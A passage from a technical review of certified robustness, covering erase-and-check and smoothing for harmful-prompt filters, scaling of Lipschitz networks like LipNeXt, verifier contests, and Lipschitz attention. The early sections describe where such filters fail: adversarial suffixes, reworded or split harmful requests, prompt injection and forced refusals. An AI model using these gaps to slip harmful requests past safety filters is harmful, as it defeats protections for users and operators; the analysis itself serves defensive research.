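Randomized smoothing could also protect a filter, and Kumar and colleagues calculated how well it might work. In their version, the filter again reads the prompt with 0 to *d* tokens removed from the end, but the prompt counts as harmful only if the filter labels most versions harmful. If an attacker adds *a* tokens at the end, the *a* versions with fewer than *a* tokens removed still contain some of them, and in the worst case the filter labels all of these versions safe. With *d* = 20 there are 21 versions,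 so the majority vote cannot guarantee detection when more than 10 tokens are added, while erase-and-check's guarantee covers up to 20.

The actual limit is usually lower. A request that has lost its last few words may no longer look harmful, so some versions count as votes for "safe" even without an attack. Kumar and colleagues compared erase-and-check with the best possible result for smoothing on 50 harmful requests, and smoothing did much worse at most lengths.

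The comparison also shows that any smoothing proof for prompts has to assume the model already gives the right answer on most of the randomly damaged copies. This is reasonable for a sentiment classifier, because many words in a review show the writer's opinion. But a harmful request may depend on one word, and deleting it leaves a harmless question. Kumar and colleagues also mention self-denoising, a smoothing method for large language models in which the model repairs the damaged copies before classifying them. It protects sentiment analysis against small changes to the prompt, so it does not deal with an attacker who adds more text than the request contained.

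Erase-and-check does better because a safety filter has to resist attacks in only one direction, from "harmful" to "safe", so a single "harmful" verdict can be enough to classify a prompt as harmful. An image classifier cannot use this rule, because an attacker may want to change any label to any other.

### Long documents and reworded requests

Smoothing and erase-and-check work on large models, where interval bounds do not, because they treat the network as a black box. Erase-and-check does not even involve the chatbot it protects, since its proof is about which versions of the prompt the filter reads. The chatbot can therefore be a frontier model that people can use only over the internet, and nobody has to build a transformer that is easy to certify. The remaining difficulty is the filter, which is itself a neural network, and the evidence that it judges prompts correctly comes from tests.

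Erase-and-check takes much longer on longer inputs. Chatbots now read whole documents, and catching a block of up to 20 tokens hidden anywhere in a 10,000-token document takes about 200,000 checks. Kumar and colleagues' safe prompts averaged about 14 tokens, which allows only 105 blocks, so their 0.3 seconds works out to about 3 milliseconds per check. At that speed the document would take almost ten minutes, even if the filter took no longer to read a long text than a short one.

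The guarantee also does not cover prompt injection. The proof assumes that the original text is harmful and the added tokens disguise it, whereas a prompt injection adds harmful tokens to a harmless document. Removing those tokens leaves a document that the filter should label safe, so the theorem does not guarantee that the filter will detect the injection.

An outsider who can add text to a document can also try to make the filter reject it. Kumar and colleagues do not certify against this, because a user has little reason to make a safe request look harmful. That reason applies when the user writes the whole prompt, but not when a company's agent reads emails from strangers. A stranger could add a line that makes the filter refuse the message, and checking more shortened versions of the message would make refusal more likely.

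The most important gap is rewording. The theorem covers a request only if the filter catches it in its original form. A reworded request counts as a new original, so the guarantee does not apply if the filter misses it. Kumar and colleagues suggest, as future work, certificates that also allow changes to the request itself. Synonym certificates might cover some of those changes, but they leave out most paraphrases.

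The guarantee also applies only to the filter's verdict. It does not cover harmful requests split into harmless-looking questions, or limit what the chatbot writes after the filter lets a prompt through. Limiting the chatbot's output would take a different kind of proof, one that bounds harmful replies over many conversations.

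## How far certified robustness has scaled

Erase-and-check can protect a chatbot of any size, but the value of most other certificates for advanced AI depends on how large and accurate a certifiable network can be. Nearly all the evidence on this comes from image classifiers, mostly tested on CIFAR-10 (ten kinds of object) and ImageNet (a thousand).

### Lipschitz networks from 2021 to 2026

Lipschitz networks have the longest record of results at a single radius. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) compares the network it introduces with its predecessors at the usual ℓ2 radius of 36/255. All the certificates in the table are deterministic. The table marks the networks whose developers added images from a diffusion model to the training set, because this makes a large difference.

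| Task | Year | Network | Parameters | Generated pictures | Plain accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2021 | Cayley Large | 21 million | no | 74.6% | 61.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2022 | LOT-20 | 18 million | no | 77.1% | 64.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2024 | LiResNet | 83 million | no | 81.0% | 69.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2025 | BRONet | 68 million | no | 81.6% | 70.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2025 | BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% |
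| CIFAR-10 | 2026 | LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2026 | LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| ImageNet | 2023 | LiResNet | 51 million | no | 45.6% | 35.0% |
| ImageNet | 2024 | LiResNet++ | 83 million | yes | 49.0% | 38.3% |
| ImageNet | 2025 | BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| ImageNet | 2025 | BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| ImageNet | 2026 | LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 55.9% | 40.3% |
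| ImageNet | 2026 | LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0% | 41.2% |

On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy rose by 12 points in five years without generated training images, and by 20 points with them. The best LipNeXt model classifies 92.7% of unaltered images correctly, while ordinary networks exceed 95%. In 2023, Leino described a gap of about 35 points between the best certified accuracy and ordinary accuracy, which has since narrowed to about 13.

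ImageNet is much harder. Always giving the same answer would score 0.1% there, so 41.2% certified accuracy is a real achievement. But LipNeXt, with two billion parameters, classifies 57.0% of unaltered ImageNet pictures correctly. AlexNet, the 2012 network that Szegedy and colleagues tricked into labeling altered pictures as ostriches, got about 59% with around 60 million parameters, and the best ordinary classifiers now exceed 90%. These certificates also hold only at a tiny radius.

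### What the extra parameters bought

Hu and colleagues report that most earlier Lipschitz networks had 32 million parameters or fewer, and that their gains levelled off quickly as they grew. One exception, a 2023 network called SLL, had 1.1 billion parameters but certified only 23.2% of images on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. LipNeXt certified 32.0% on the same dataset with 64 million parameters.

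LipNeXt's main advance is that it keeps improving as it grows. Its layers stay 1-Lipschitz throughout training and need only matrix multiplications and image shifts, so it runs well on ordinary AI hardware. On eight H100 GPUs, one pass through ImageNet's training images took 17.8 minutes for the two-billion-parameter version and 5.3 minutes for LiResNet, which is about forty times smaller.

Hu and colleagues tested how certified accuracy changes with model size on 400 ImageNet classes, at the much larger radius ε = 1. They scaled the models by either widening the layers or adding more of them.

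| Parameters (approximate) | Wider layers, always 32 of them | More layers, always 2,048 wide |
|---|---|---|
| 64 million | 22.9% | 22.4% |
| 128 million | 24.5% | 24.7% |
| 256 million | 26.2% | 26.2% |
| 512 million | 28.2% | 26.9% |
| 1 billion | 30.0% | 26.8% |

Each doubling through wider layers added 1.6 to 2.0 points, with no sign of levelling off. Adding layers seems to have stopped helping beyond 64. But in another comparison, Hu and colleagues report 28.9% rather than 26.8% for what appears to be the same 128-layer network, so the evidence about depth is unclear.

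On the full ImageNet, the gains from size were smaller. Going from one billion to two billion parameters added 0.9 points at 36/255 and 1.3 points at ε = 1. Hu and colleagues report improvements over earlier Lipschitz networks of 3 points at 36/255 and up to 8 points at ε = 1, but both comparisons need context.

At ε = 1, certified accuracy on ImageNet rose from 14.2% with the 51-million-parameter LiResNet to 22.4% with LipNeXt. A perturbation of this size, spread evenly over an image, changes each pixel value by about two-thirds of a grey level. When trained for this radius, LiResNet classified only 18.8% of unaltered images correctly. LipNeXt classified 41.0% correctly, still 16 points less than the version trained for the smaller radius.

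LipNeXt's 3-point lead at radius 36/255 is over networks with fewer than 100 million parameters. BRONet trained with generated images reached 40.7% certified accuracy on ImageNet, half a point less than a LipNeXt with 23 times as many parameters trained without them. The extra data therefore helped almost as much as the extra two billion parameters. Hu and colleagues did not combine the two on ImageNet, and doing so would probably certify more than 41.2%.

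Enlarging a network without adding data can also lower its certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 without generated pictures, the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt beat the 64-million one by 2.0 points at 36/255 but was 0.4 points worse at 72/255 and 2.6 points worse at 108/255. Hu and colleagues attribute such losses to robust overfitting, in which a network learns to be robust around its training pictures in ways that don't carry over to new ones. In their comparison, the best certified accuracy at 108/255 without generated pictures is still the 49.0% of AOL, a 2022 network that gave up plain accuracy for it, while LipNeXt's best is 45.9%.

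Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt with 16-bit numbers but describe no allowance for rounding in its certificates, so these figures apply to a network that computes without rounding.

### Randomized smoothing on ImageNet

Smoothing does not restrict the network's design, so it could use accurate ImageNet classifiers long before Lipschitz networks became competitive on ImageNet. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. In 2022, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues reached 71% at the same radius in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*. They used a diffusion model to remove the noise from each noisy copy, then ran the result through an existing classifier without retraining it.

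A certificate at radius 0.5 also covers every smaller radius, so these smoothed classifiers certify at least 49% and 71% at 36/255, or 0.141. LipNeXt's 41.2% in 2026 is lower than what smoothing achieved in 2019, even though the smoothing results hold at more than three times the radius.

The comparison has two weaknesses. Mangal and colleagues note that researchers usually evaluate smoothing on 500 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures, because certification takes so long. With that sample, an estimate of 71% could be off by about 4 points, far less than the gap with LipNeXt. Smoothing's certificates are also probabilistic.

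Hu and colleagues argue that even an error rate below 0.1% makes smoothing unsuitable where a guarantee must be absolute, and that a lower rate would take far more noisy copies. An attacker who can submit the same picture a thousand times might expect as many as one false certificate. But a lower error rate is easier to achieve than they suggest. With 100,000 copies, cutting the error rate from one in a thousand to one in a billion reduces the largest possible radius only from 3.8σ to about 3.5σ.

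Computation is a bigger problem. The number of noisy copies of the input need not rise as the network grows, so in theory it doesn't prevent smoothing a very large model. In practice, an operator who can barely afford to run a model once per request will not run it 100,000 times.

### The effect of more data

Training on generated images raised BRONet's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 7.7 points and LipNeXt's by 6.0 points at the same size. Brau and colleagues report that certified accuracy kept rising with the number of generated images, and cite Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2024) for a similar benefit. They also cite Prach and Lampert's *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, in which doubling the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5 points of certified accuracy.

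At a gain of 5 points per doubling of the data, 10 more points take four times the data, 20 take sixteen times, and 30 take sixty-four times. This is practical at first, when the training set is small. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and a developer can generate many times that number. But each further 5 points takes as much new data as all the data used before it, and a rate measured on one small dataset may not hold for long.

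The best evidence on where further scaling leads comes from adversarial training, which gives no certificates. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on 300 million different generated pictures. According to Brau and colleagues, this took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, and the network classified 74% of pictures correctly under attack. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a formula to their results. It predicts that robust accuracy will level off at about 90%, and that getting close to 90% would take around 10³⁰ operations, a billion times as many.

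That forecast is for one training method, and a better method could need much less. It still suggests how far scaling alone can go, even on small images where an attacker may change each pixel value by at most 8/255.

A certificate at this ℓ∞ radius is much harder to get. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks they describe as state of the art in certified training. The best of these at 8/255 classified 57.2% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 35.5%, less than half the accuracy Bartoldson and colleagues achieved against known attacks. Better attacks and better certifiers may each narrow this gap.

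### Exact verification

Exact verifiers work on networks that weren't built to have a small Lipschitz constant. Their progress is clearest on the aircraft collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues verified in 2017. The original checks took seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 verification contest, three programs solved all 186 problems on these networks, with a limit of about two minutes per problem.

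*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven programs, and the 2026 ranking has thirteen. α,β-CROWN won both years, and in 2026 it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, came second with 3,108. Ladner and colleagues list eight programs that gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a counterexample. The list includes α,β-CROWN, with one such case, but not Vibecheck.

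These totals overstate how much the verifiers can do, because many of the problems are easy. An organiser entered a deliberately simple program that looks for an attack and, if it finds none, tries bound propagation without branch and bound. It settled 1,551 problems, or 46%. Other problems are reused from earlier years of the contest. The largest network, VGG16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters, first appeared in the contest in 2022.

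For a new set of problems, Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, trained six image classifiers with recent certified-training methods. He then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, for up to 1,000 seconds each. It reached no answer in 2,994 of the 60,000 cases, and those cases took about 830 hours of computing. The networks in the table are for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255.

| Network | Plain accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided | Range for true robust accuracy |
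|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% | 66.0% to 72.6% |
| Wider | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% | 60.3% to 74.6% |

Widening the network raised its accuracy on unperturbed inputs but more than doubled the share of cases the verifier could not decide. The wider network's range of possible robust accuracy contains the narrower network's entire range, so it may be more or less robust. Ladner and colleagues conclude that verification is becoming a bottleneck, because better training has limited value if verifying the results takes too much computation. LipNeXt avoids this bottleneck because it produces a certificate along with each prediction.

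The contest also shows how network size and the kind of property relate.

| What the verifier has to prove | Parameters | Input values |
|---|---|---|
| A drone's controller keeps a simulated drone stable | 275 | 6 |
| Collision-avoidance advice follows set rules | 13,000 | 5 |
| Predicted settings for a power grid come close to meeting its physical limits | 4,000 to 680,000 | 22 to 402 |
| A small vision transformer keeps its label on CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ radius 1/255 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
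| A classifier keeps its label on CIFAR-100, with 100 kinds of object | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
| VGG16 keeps its label when between one pixel and all of them change | 138 million | about 150,000 |

The properties closest to real-world safety are checked on small networks with few inputs, while large networks are checked only for whether their labels stay the same under small input changes. This is partly because of which problems people submitted and partly because of how the methods work. A verifier can divide the range of five inputs into small pieces and check each one, but it can't do this for 150,000 inputs.

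The contest has improved its language for writing properties, which can now express relations between several networks or between several runs of the same one. For example, a property can require that a larger input never gives a smaller output. Entrants have already used this format to write new problems about the collision-avoidance networks.

It also includes safeNLP, a test closer to chatbots. Its networks decide, for example, whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot, a question that some laws require chatbots to answer honestly. The designers wrote many rewordings of each sentence, some with the help of a language model, and used a separate network to turn each rewording into a list of 30 numbers. The verifier must prove that every point in the smallest box around these lists gets the right label. This covers rewordings of whole sentences, which synonym certificates leave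 out. But the verified network has only about 4,000 parameters, and the proof does not cover the network that turns sentences into numbers. A new rewording may also fall outside the box.

### Limits that come from dimension

Two mathematical results suggest that some of these difficulties will not go away with better engineering. One concerns smoothing against ℓ∞ changes. Covering a change of ε in each of d values takes an ℓ2 radius of ε√d, and 100,000 copies give at most 3.8σ, so the noise needs a standard deviation of at least

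σ = ε√d / 3.8.

To certify ε = 8/255, randomized smoothing needs noise with a standard deviation of 0.46 for a CIFAR-10 picture and 3.2 for an ImageNet picture, where 1 is the difference between black and white. An ImageNet picture with that much noise looks like static. Blum, Dick and colleagues proved in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (2020) that any other noise distribution that works for every base classifier must also grow with the square root of the input dimension for almost all the pixels.

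The formula requires more noise for larger pictures, but larger pictures also contain more redundant information. Averaging each 7 × 7 block of a 224 × 224 picture gives a 32 × 32 picture and reduces the noise by a factor of 7, from 3.2 to 0.46, which is the level the formula requires for a CIFAR-10 picture. The barrier therefore makes an ImageNet picture about as hard to certify as a small, very noisy version of itself. That is still too hard for a task with a thousand classes, but more pixels alone do not make it harder.

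The other result is the law of robustness, which Bubeck and Sellke proved in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021). Suppose that a network with p parameters fits n training examples, each with d input values, and that the labels contain some random noise. If the network fits the examples so closely that it has learned part of the noise, its Lipschitz constant is at least about

√(nd / p),

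ignoring constants and logarithms, and with inputs scaled to a length of about 1.

A slowly changing function of many variables is nearly constant almost everywhere. At a random d-dimensional input, a function with Lipschitz constant L differs noticeably from its average with probability roughly e^(−d/L²). A fixed function must do this n times to follow the noise at n separate inputs, which has probability roughly e^(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly e^p different functions, so one of them is likely to succeed only if p is at least roughly nd/L². This means L must be at least roughly √(nd/p).

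On this account, a smooth network that fits n training examples of dimension d needs around nd parameters, far more than the n or so needed to fit them without smoothness. For CIFAR-10, nd is about 150 million, and the largest LipNeXt networks exceed this. For ImageNet, it is about 190 billion, nearly a hundred times the number of parameters in the largest LipNeXt.

The results are loosely consistent with this law. Hu and colleagues report that earlier Lipschitz models often fitted their training data poorly. On ImageNet, wider networks were still improving at two billion parameters. On CIFAR-10, where LipNeXt has more parameters than the law requires, the limiting factor seems to be the amount of data. But the law assumes that inputs are spread out like points on a high-dimensional sphere. Real pictures vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, so the number of parameters needed may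 be much lower. The law also gives only a minimum, so a network with enough parameters may still not be robust on new pictures.

### What this implies for larger models

Certification may have started to follow the pattern of the rest of machine learning, where more parameters and data give steady gains. The CIFAR-10 results and the constant gains from wider layers support this optimistic reading, and the law of robustness predicts that ImageNet networks have room to grow. Hu and colleagues draw the same conclusion and plan to train LipNeXt on large sets of captioned images.

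Certified accuracy on ImageNet at 36/255 rose by 6.2 points between 2023 and 2026, but the number of parameters rose about fortyfold. In October 2026, Mistral reported that its language model Large 4 has about 1.05 trillion parameters, roughly 500 times as many as the largest LipNeXt, or nine doublings. If each doubling added as much certified accuracy as the last one did, a LipNeXt of that size would certify about 49% of ImageNet pictures at 36/255 and 34% at ε = 1. This is a crude extrapolation from one step, and more data would probably give better results. But it gives no reason to expect that size alone will bring certified accuracy up to ordinary accuracy.

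The available evidence therefore suggests steady but slowing progress. For advanced AI, though, it matters more that the certified property has not changed. In both 2021 and 2026, the certificates guarantee that an image keeps its label when its pixels change by a total distance of at most 36/255. Even for a trillion-parameter classifier with 90% certified accuracy, they would guarantee only this. Verifiers can handle more meaningful properties, as in the contest's drone, aircraft and power grid problems, but the networks in those problems have at most 680,000 parameters.

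A supporter of certification can fairly reply that norm-ball robustness was never meant to be the final property, and that learning to train large networks with a known Lipschitz constant is worthwhile whatever the constant is later used for. Before 2026 it was unclear whether such networks could gain anything from a billion parameters, and LipNeXt showed that they can. But LipNeXt does not use attention, which current language models depend on. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and the transformers that must keep their labels under perturbation in the verification contest have two or three layers.

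## What a competitive certifiable architecture would need

LipNeXt reached two billion parameters by leaving out attention, the operation that lets each part of a transformer's input draw on every other part. A certifiable language model that could compete with current ones would need either a form of attention with a small Lipschitz constant or a substitute that works as well on text, and developers would have to want to use it.

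### Why ordinary attention has no Lipschitz constant

A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers. An attention layer transforms these lists with learned matrices, then compares every token with every other by a dot product, which multiplies two lists number by number and adds up the products. It converts the resulting scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and replaces each token's list with a weighted average of all the transformed lists.

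The smallest example has two tokens, x₁ and x₂, each a single number, with every learned weight set to 1. The first token's score is x₁² with itself and x₁x₂ with the other, so its new value is

f = (x₁ · e^(x₁²) + x₂ · e^(x₁x₂)) / (e^(x₁²) + e^(x₁x₂)).

When x₁ = 0, both scores are zero, each token has a weight of 1/2, and f = x₂/2. If x₁ now rises slightly, the first token passes on half of its own increase. Its score with the second token also rises, x₂ times as fast as x₁ does. This moves weight to the second token at a rate of x₂/4, and that weight multiplies x₂. Altogether,

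df/dx₁ = 1/2 + x₂²/4.

At x₁ = 0, the output's rate of change with respect to x₁ is 25.5 when x₂ = 10 and 2,500.5 when x₂ = 100. In the second case, raising x₁ from 0 to 0.01 moves the output from 50 to about 73. The rate grows without limit as x₂ grows, so no Lipschitz constant holds for all inputs.

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) gave the general proof in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*. They showed that the rate of change contains the variance of the tokens under the attention weights, which is x₂²/4 in the example. Tokens that are far apart make the variance large, and nothing in the layer limits how far apart they can be. The result holds for every ℓp norm.

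Real models receive bounded inputs, and Kim and colleagues point out that attention does have a Lipschitz constant on a bounded set of inputs. But the constant depends on the size of the set. If tokens can be as large as 10, the example shows that one layer's constant is at least 25.5, and multiplying this over 12 layers gives more than 10¹⁶. Each layer's range of inputs also depends on the weights of the layers before it. A certificate only needs a bound near one input, and researchers have derived several such bounds for attention. According to *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field, the bound grows with the size of the input and the length of the sequence.

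### Attention based on distance

Kim and colleagues replaced the dot product with a squared distance, so that tokens attend most to those near them:

score = −‖xᵢW − xⱼW‖² / √(D/H).

Here W is a learned matrix, D is the length of each token's list, and H is the number of heads, which are copies of the attention operation that run side by side. Ordinary attention learns separate matrices for the two tokens in a comparison. Kim and colleagues used the same matrix for both, because with separate matrices the layer still has no Lipschitz constant.

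In the two-token example, the first token's score with itself is now 0 and its score with the other is −(x₁ − x₂)². If x₂ = 100 and x₁ is near 0, the second token gets almost no weight, so the output changes with x₁ at a rate of 1. Across all values of x₁ and x₂, this rate never exceeds about 1.30.

Longer sequences weaken this protection. If N − 1 tokens sit together at a distance r from the first, each has a weight proportional to e^(−r²), but jointly they hold half of the total weight when r² = ln(N − 1). The variance is then r²/4, so the rate of change can grow with the logarithm of the sequence length. The bound that Kim and colleagues proved for ℓ∞ changes grows in the same way. For ℓ2 changes, it also contains √N:

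L ≤ √N · (4c + 1) × a factor for the weights and head size,

where c is the solution of c · e^(c+1) = N − 1. For 1,000 tokens, √N · (4c + 1) is about 590, and for a million tokens it is about 43,000.

The new attention lost little accuracy on a small task, predicting the next character of text. Kim and colleagues trained every model at a fixed learning rate and measured the average error in its probabilities, where lower is better. Ordinary attention did best with 8 layers, at 1.017, and distance-based attention reached 1.008 with 12 layers. Dividing distance-based attention by its bound, which brought its constant below 1, gave a best result of 1.029, with 16 layers.

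Those models still had no useful overall bound. A transformer adds each block's output to its input, and x + f(x) can change up to twice as fast as x even when f has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Over sixteen such additions, the bound grows to 65,536. This did not matter for Kim and colleagues' purpose, because they wanted invertible layers, and a constant below 1 in each block is enough for that.

### Lipschitz vision transformers

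*LipsFormer* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2023) replaces every part of a vision transformer that lacks a Lipschitz constant. One such part is layer normalisation, which subtracts the average from each token's list of numbers and divides by the standard deviation. If the numbers are almost equal, it divides by almost zero, which can greatly amplify small changes in the input. *LipsFormer* subtracts the average without dividing. Kim and colleagues give layer normalisation a finite bound, which is consistent with this if the formula includes the small constant that software usually adds to the variance. The bound is then large, since a constant of 0.00001 allows small changes to be amplified by a factor of about 316.

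For attention, they scale each list to a length of about 1 before comparing, which stops large tokens from producing large scores. The main term of their ℓ2 bound is

2N(N − 1) · ντ‖W_K‖ / √ε,

where ν and τ are scaling numbers, W_K is the matrix for one side of the comparison, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The bound grows with the square of the sequence length, and 2N(N − 1) is already about two million for 1,000 tokens. Qi and colleagues also multiply each block's output by a small number, such as 0.1, before adding it to the input.

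A version of Swin-Tiny, a small vision transformer, built this way classified 82.7% of ImageNet pictures correctly, far more than any 1-Lipschitz network. Qi and colleagues could reach this accuracy because they imposed their limits only at the start of training, to keep it stable, and did not need a small Lipschitz constant at the end. A network can therefore have a Lipschitz bound and keep its accuracy if the bound is allowed to grow too large for useful certification.

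Attempts to force the Lipschitz constant down have been less successful. *CertViT* (2023) reports that simply restricting a transformer to a low Lipschitz constant makes it hard to train and leaves both plain and certified accuracy very low. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (2023), which introduced the LiResNet design, found that no Lipschitz transformer beat a LiResNet of the same configuration on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. It attributes this to loose bounds on the substitutes for attention. Menon, Franco and Günnemann (2025), in *LipShiFT*, also describe tight bounds for transformers as a significant challenge, and they based their own certifiable vision network on shifts.

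For text, Xu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Certifiably Robust Transformers with 1-Lipschitz Self-Attention*, made all the learned matrices in attention orthogonal, so that multiplying a vector by them doesn't change its length. They then bounded the remaining step, which converts scores into weights, by adding up the contributions of its separate elements. On several language tasks, they report better certificates than earlier methods gave for transformers. But in 2026 Brau and colleagues still knew of no transformer with certificates to match those of convolutional networks, and they judged Lipschitz transformers better suited to stable training than to certification.

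### A language model with an enforced bound

In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test on ordinary text. They trained language models with 145 million parameters, changing the standard design in several ways to keep a proven bound on the Lipschitz constant throughout training.

They divided the attention scores by the length d of the lists instead of its square root. Earlier work had proved that attention of this kind is 1-Lipschitz as long as the tokens have a size of at most 1, where a token's size is the root mean square of its numbers. They also replaced the usual addition x + block(x) with a weighted average. For a network of K blocks,

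output = ((K − 1)/K) · x + (1/K) · block(x).

If each of the K blocks has a constant B above 1, the whole network's constant is at most (1 + (B − 1)/K)^K, which is less than e^(B−1). Blocks with a constant of 3 would give the network a constant of at most 7.4 at any depth. After every step, the training method capped how much each weight matrix could stretch its input. The model also had no layer normalisation.

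The table gives the share of next tokens that each model predicted correctly on web text.

| Model | Proven bound | Accuracy | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | none | 39.4% | 0.7 billion |
| Tightest cap | 10 | 21.2% | 0.7 billion |
| LipsFormer design | 10¹³⁰ | 30.1% | 0.7 billion |
| Looser cap | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 0.7 billion |
| Loosest cap | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 2.8 billion |

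The model with a bound of 10 was much weaker than the ordinary one, with an average error equivalent to guessing uniformly among about 156 tokens, compared with 27 for the ordinary model. The model that matched the ordinary one has a bound too large to be useful. If the gap between its two highest scores were 10, the certified radius would be about 10⁻²⁶³, far below the smallest positive number in the standard 32-bit format, which is about 10⁻⁴⁵.

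The bound grows so fast because the proof goes through the network twice. The first pass bounds how large the numbers in each layer could become, and the second bounds how sensitive each layer could be to inputs of that size. Attention becomes more sensitive as its inputs grow, so a loose size limit on the early layers loosens the sensitivity bound on every later one.

The true constant may be far smaller than 10²⁶⁴. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation in that model was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary transformer. Newhouse and colleagues conclude that their model operates far from the worst case. They mention tighter ways to calculate the bound but did not use them. A tighter calculation might lower the bound by a hundred orders of magnitude and still leave it too large to be useful.

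They had better results on a smaller task, where a three-layer model with a bound below 2, trained on the works of Shakespeare, had a lower error than a standard baseline. They caution that the baseline may not have been tuned carefully.

### How slack multiplies

A bound for a whole network is usually the product of its layers' bounds, so small errors compound. If the proven bound for each layer is 10% larger than that layer's contribution to the true constant, the bound for 32 layers is too large by

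1.1³² ≈ 21,

and for 100 layers by 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800. A true radius of 0.24 would shrink to a certified radius of 0.011 in the first case and 0.000017 in the second. To lose no more than half of the radius over 100 layers, a designer has to keep the slack below 0.7% per layer.

The product of the layers' Lipschitz bounds can be loose even when each bound is exact. Suppose one layer keeps the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer halves the first and keeps the second. Each has a constant of 1, but together they halve both numbers, so the product overstates the true constant by a factor of 2. Sixteen such pairs in sequence overstate it by a factor of 65,536. Orthogonal matrices avoid this because they preserve length in every direction, so the product of their constants equals the true constant of the stack.

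A 1-Lipschitz network can lose accuracy even when its robustness proof is correct. A layer that shrinks some directions brings inputs closer together, and no later 1-Lipschitz layer can move them apart again. Certification requires margins that depend on that separation.

### How LipNeXt replaces attention

Hu and colleagues built LipNeXt almost entirely from operations that preserve distance. It treats a picture as a grid of positions, each with its own list of numbers. One block computes

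Z = σ(M Rᵀ S(R(X + p)) + b),

where X is the grid, p marks the positions, R and M are learned orthogonal matrices, Rᵀ undoes R, S is a shift, and b is a constant. Adding p or b leaves the distance between two pictures unchanged, and so do the matrices and the shift. The activation σ takes the absolute value of three quarters of the numbers and leaves the rest alone. It is the only part of the block that can bring pictures closer together.

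Training must keep R and M orthogonal, but an ordinary training step adds a correction to each matrix, and the result generally stretches some directions. Earlier designs let the matrix vary freely and converted it to an orthogonal one every time it was used, which was slow. Hu and colleagues instead multiply the current matrix by exp(Δ), where Δ is a small matrix equal to minus its own transpose, so the result stays orthogonal. In two dimensions, Δ is determined by a single angle θ, and exp(Δ) is a rotation by θ.

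Calculating exp(Δ) exactly takes too long for large matrices, so Hu and colleagues use I + Δ + Δ²/2 for the smallest steps. In two dimensions, this stretches lengths by a factor of about 1 + θ⁴/8. At the largest step for which they use the formula, the error is 0.0000002. Ten thousand such steps in the same plane would add 0.2%, and that much error in each of 32 layers would add about 6% to the network's Lipschitz constant. To prevent this, they replace each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after every pass through the training data. The method adds at most five matrix multiplications per update.

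The shift replaces attention as the way to combine information from different positions. It moves one sixteenth of the numbers at each position one step left, another sixteenth one step right, and likewise up and down, with no learned weights. Image networks normally use small learned filters for this purpose. Hu and colleagues proved that such a filter, applied to one number per position, preserves all distances only if it has a single non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1, which makes it a shift (with an optional change of sign). For example, a filter that adds 0.6 times a pixel to 0.8 times its neighbour multiplies the values in a uniform picture by 1.4, but shrinks those in a pattern alternating between +1 and −1 to a fifth of their size. Removing the shifts lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 20 points.

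Shifts work well for images because nearby pixels are usually related. With one step per layer, 32 layers move information only 32 positions, too few to connect a question at the end of a contract with a name on its first page. Doubling the shift length at each layer would let 20 layers reach across a million tokens. But a shift moves the same numbers the same distance whatever the text contains, while attention can retrieve the name from wherever it appears. Hu and colleagues tested LipNeXt only on images.

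### What exists in 2026

A certifiable design that could replace the transformer would have to meet seven requirements, and for most of them only a partial solution exists.

A competitive certifiable architecture would need tight bounds that stay tight when layers are stacked. LipNeXt comes closest, but only for networks made of rotations and shifts. Attention has a comparable guarantee only when the tokens stay small, as in the model with a bound of 10.

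The architecture must also mix tokens according to their content. The attention designs of Kim and colleagues and of Xu and colleagues do this, but a low Lipschitz constant limits what they can look up. If one question should retrieve the vector v and another the vector v′, a 1-Lipschitz layer can return both answers only if the questions enter it at least ‖v − v′‖ apart. A model with many facts to retrieve therefore has to keep many questions far apart, and every layer before the lookup has to preserve those distances. Nobody has shown how much this reduces a large model's ability.

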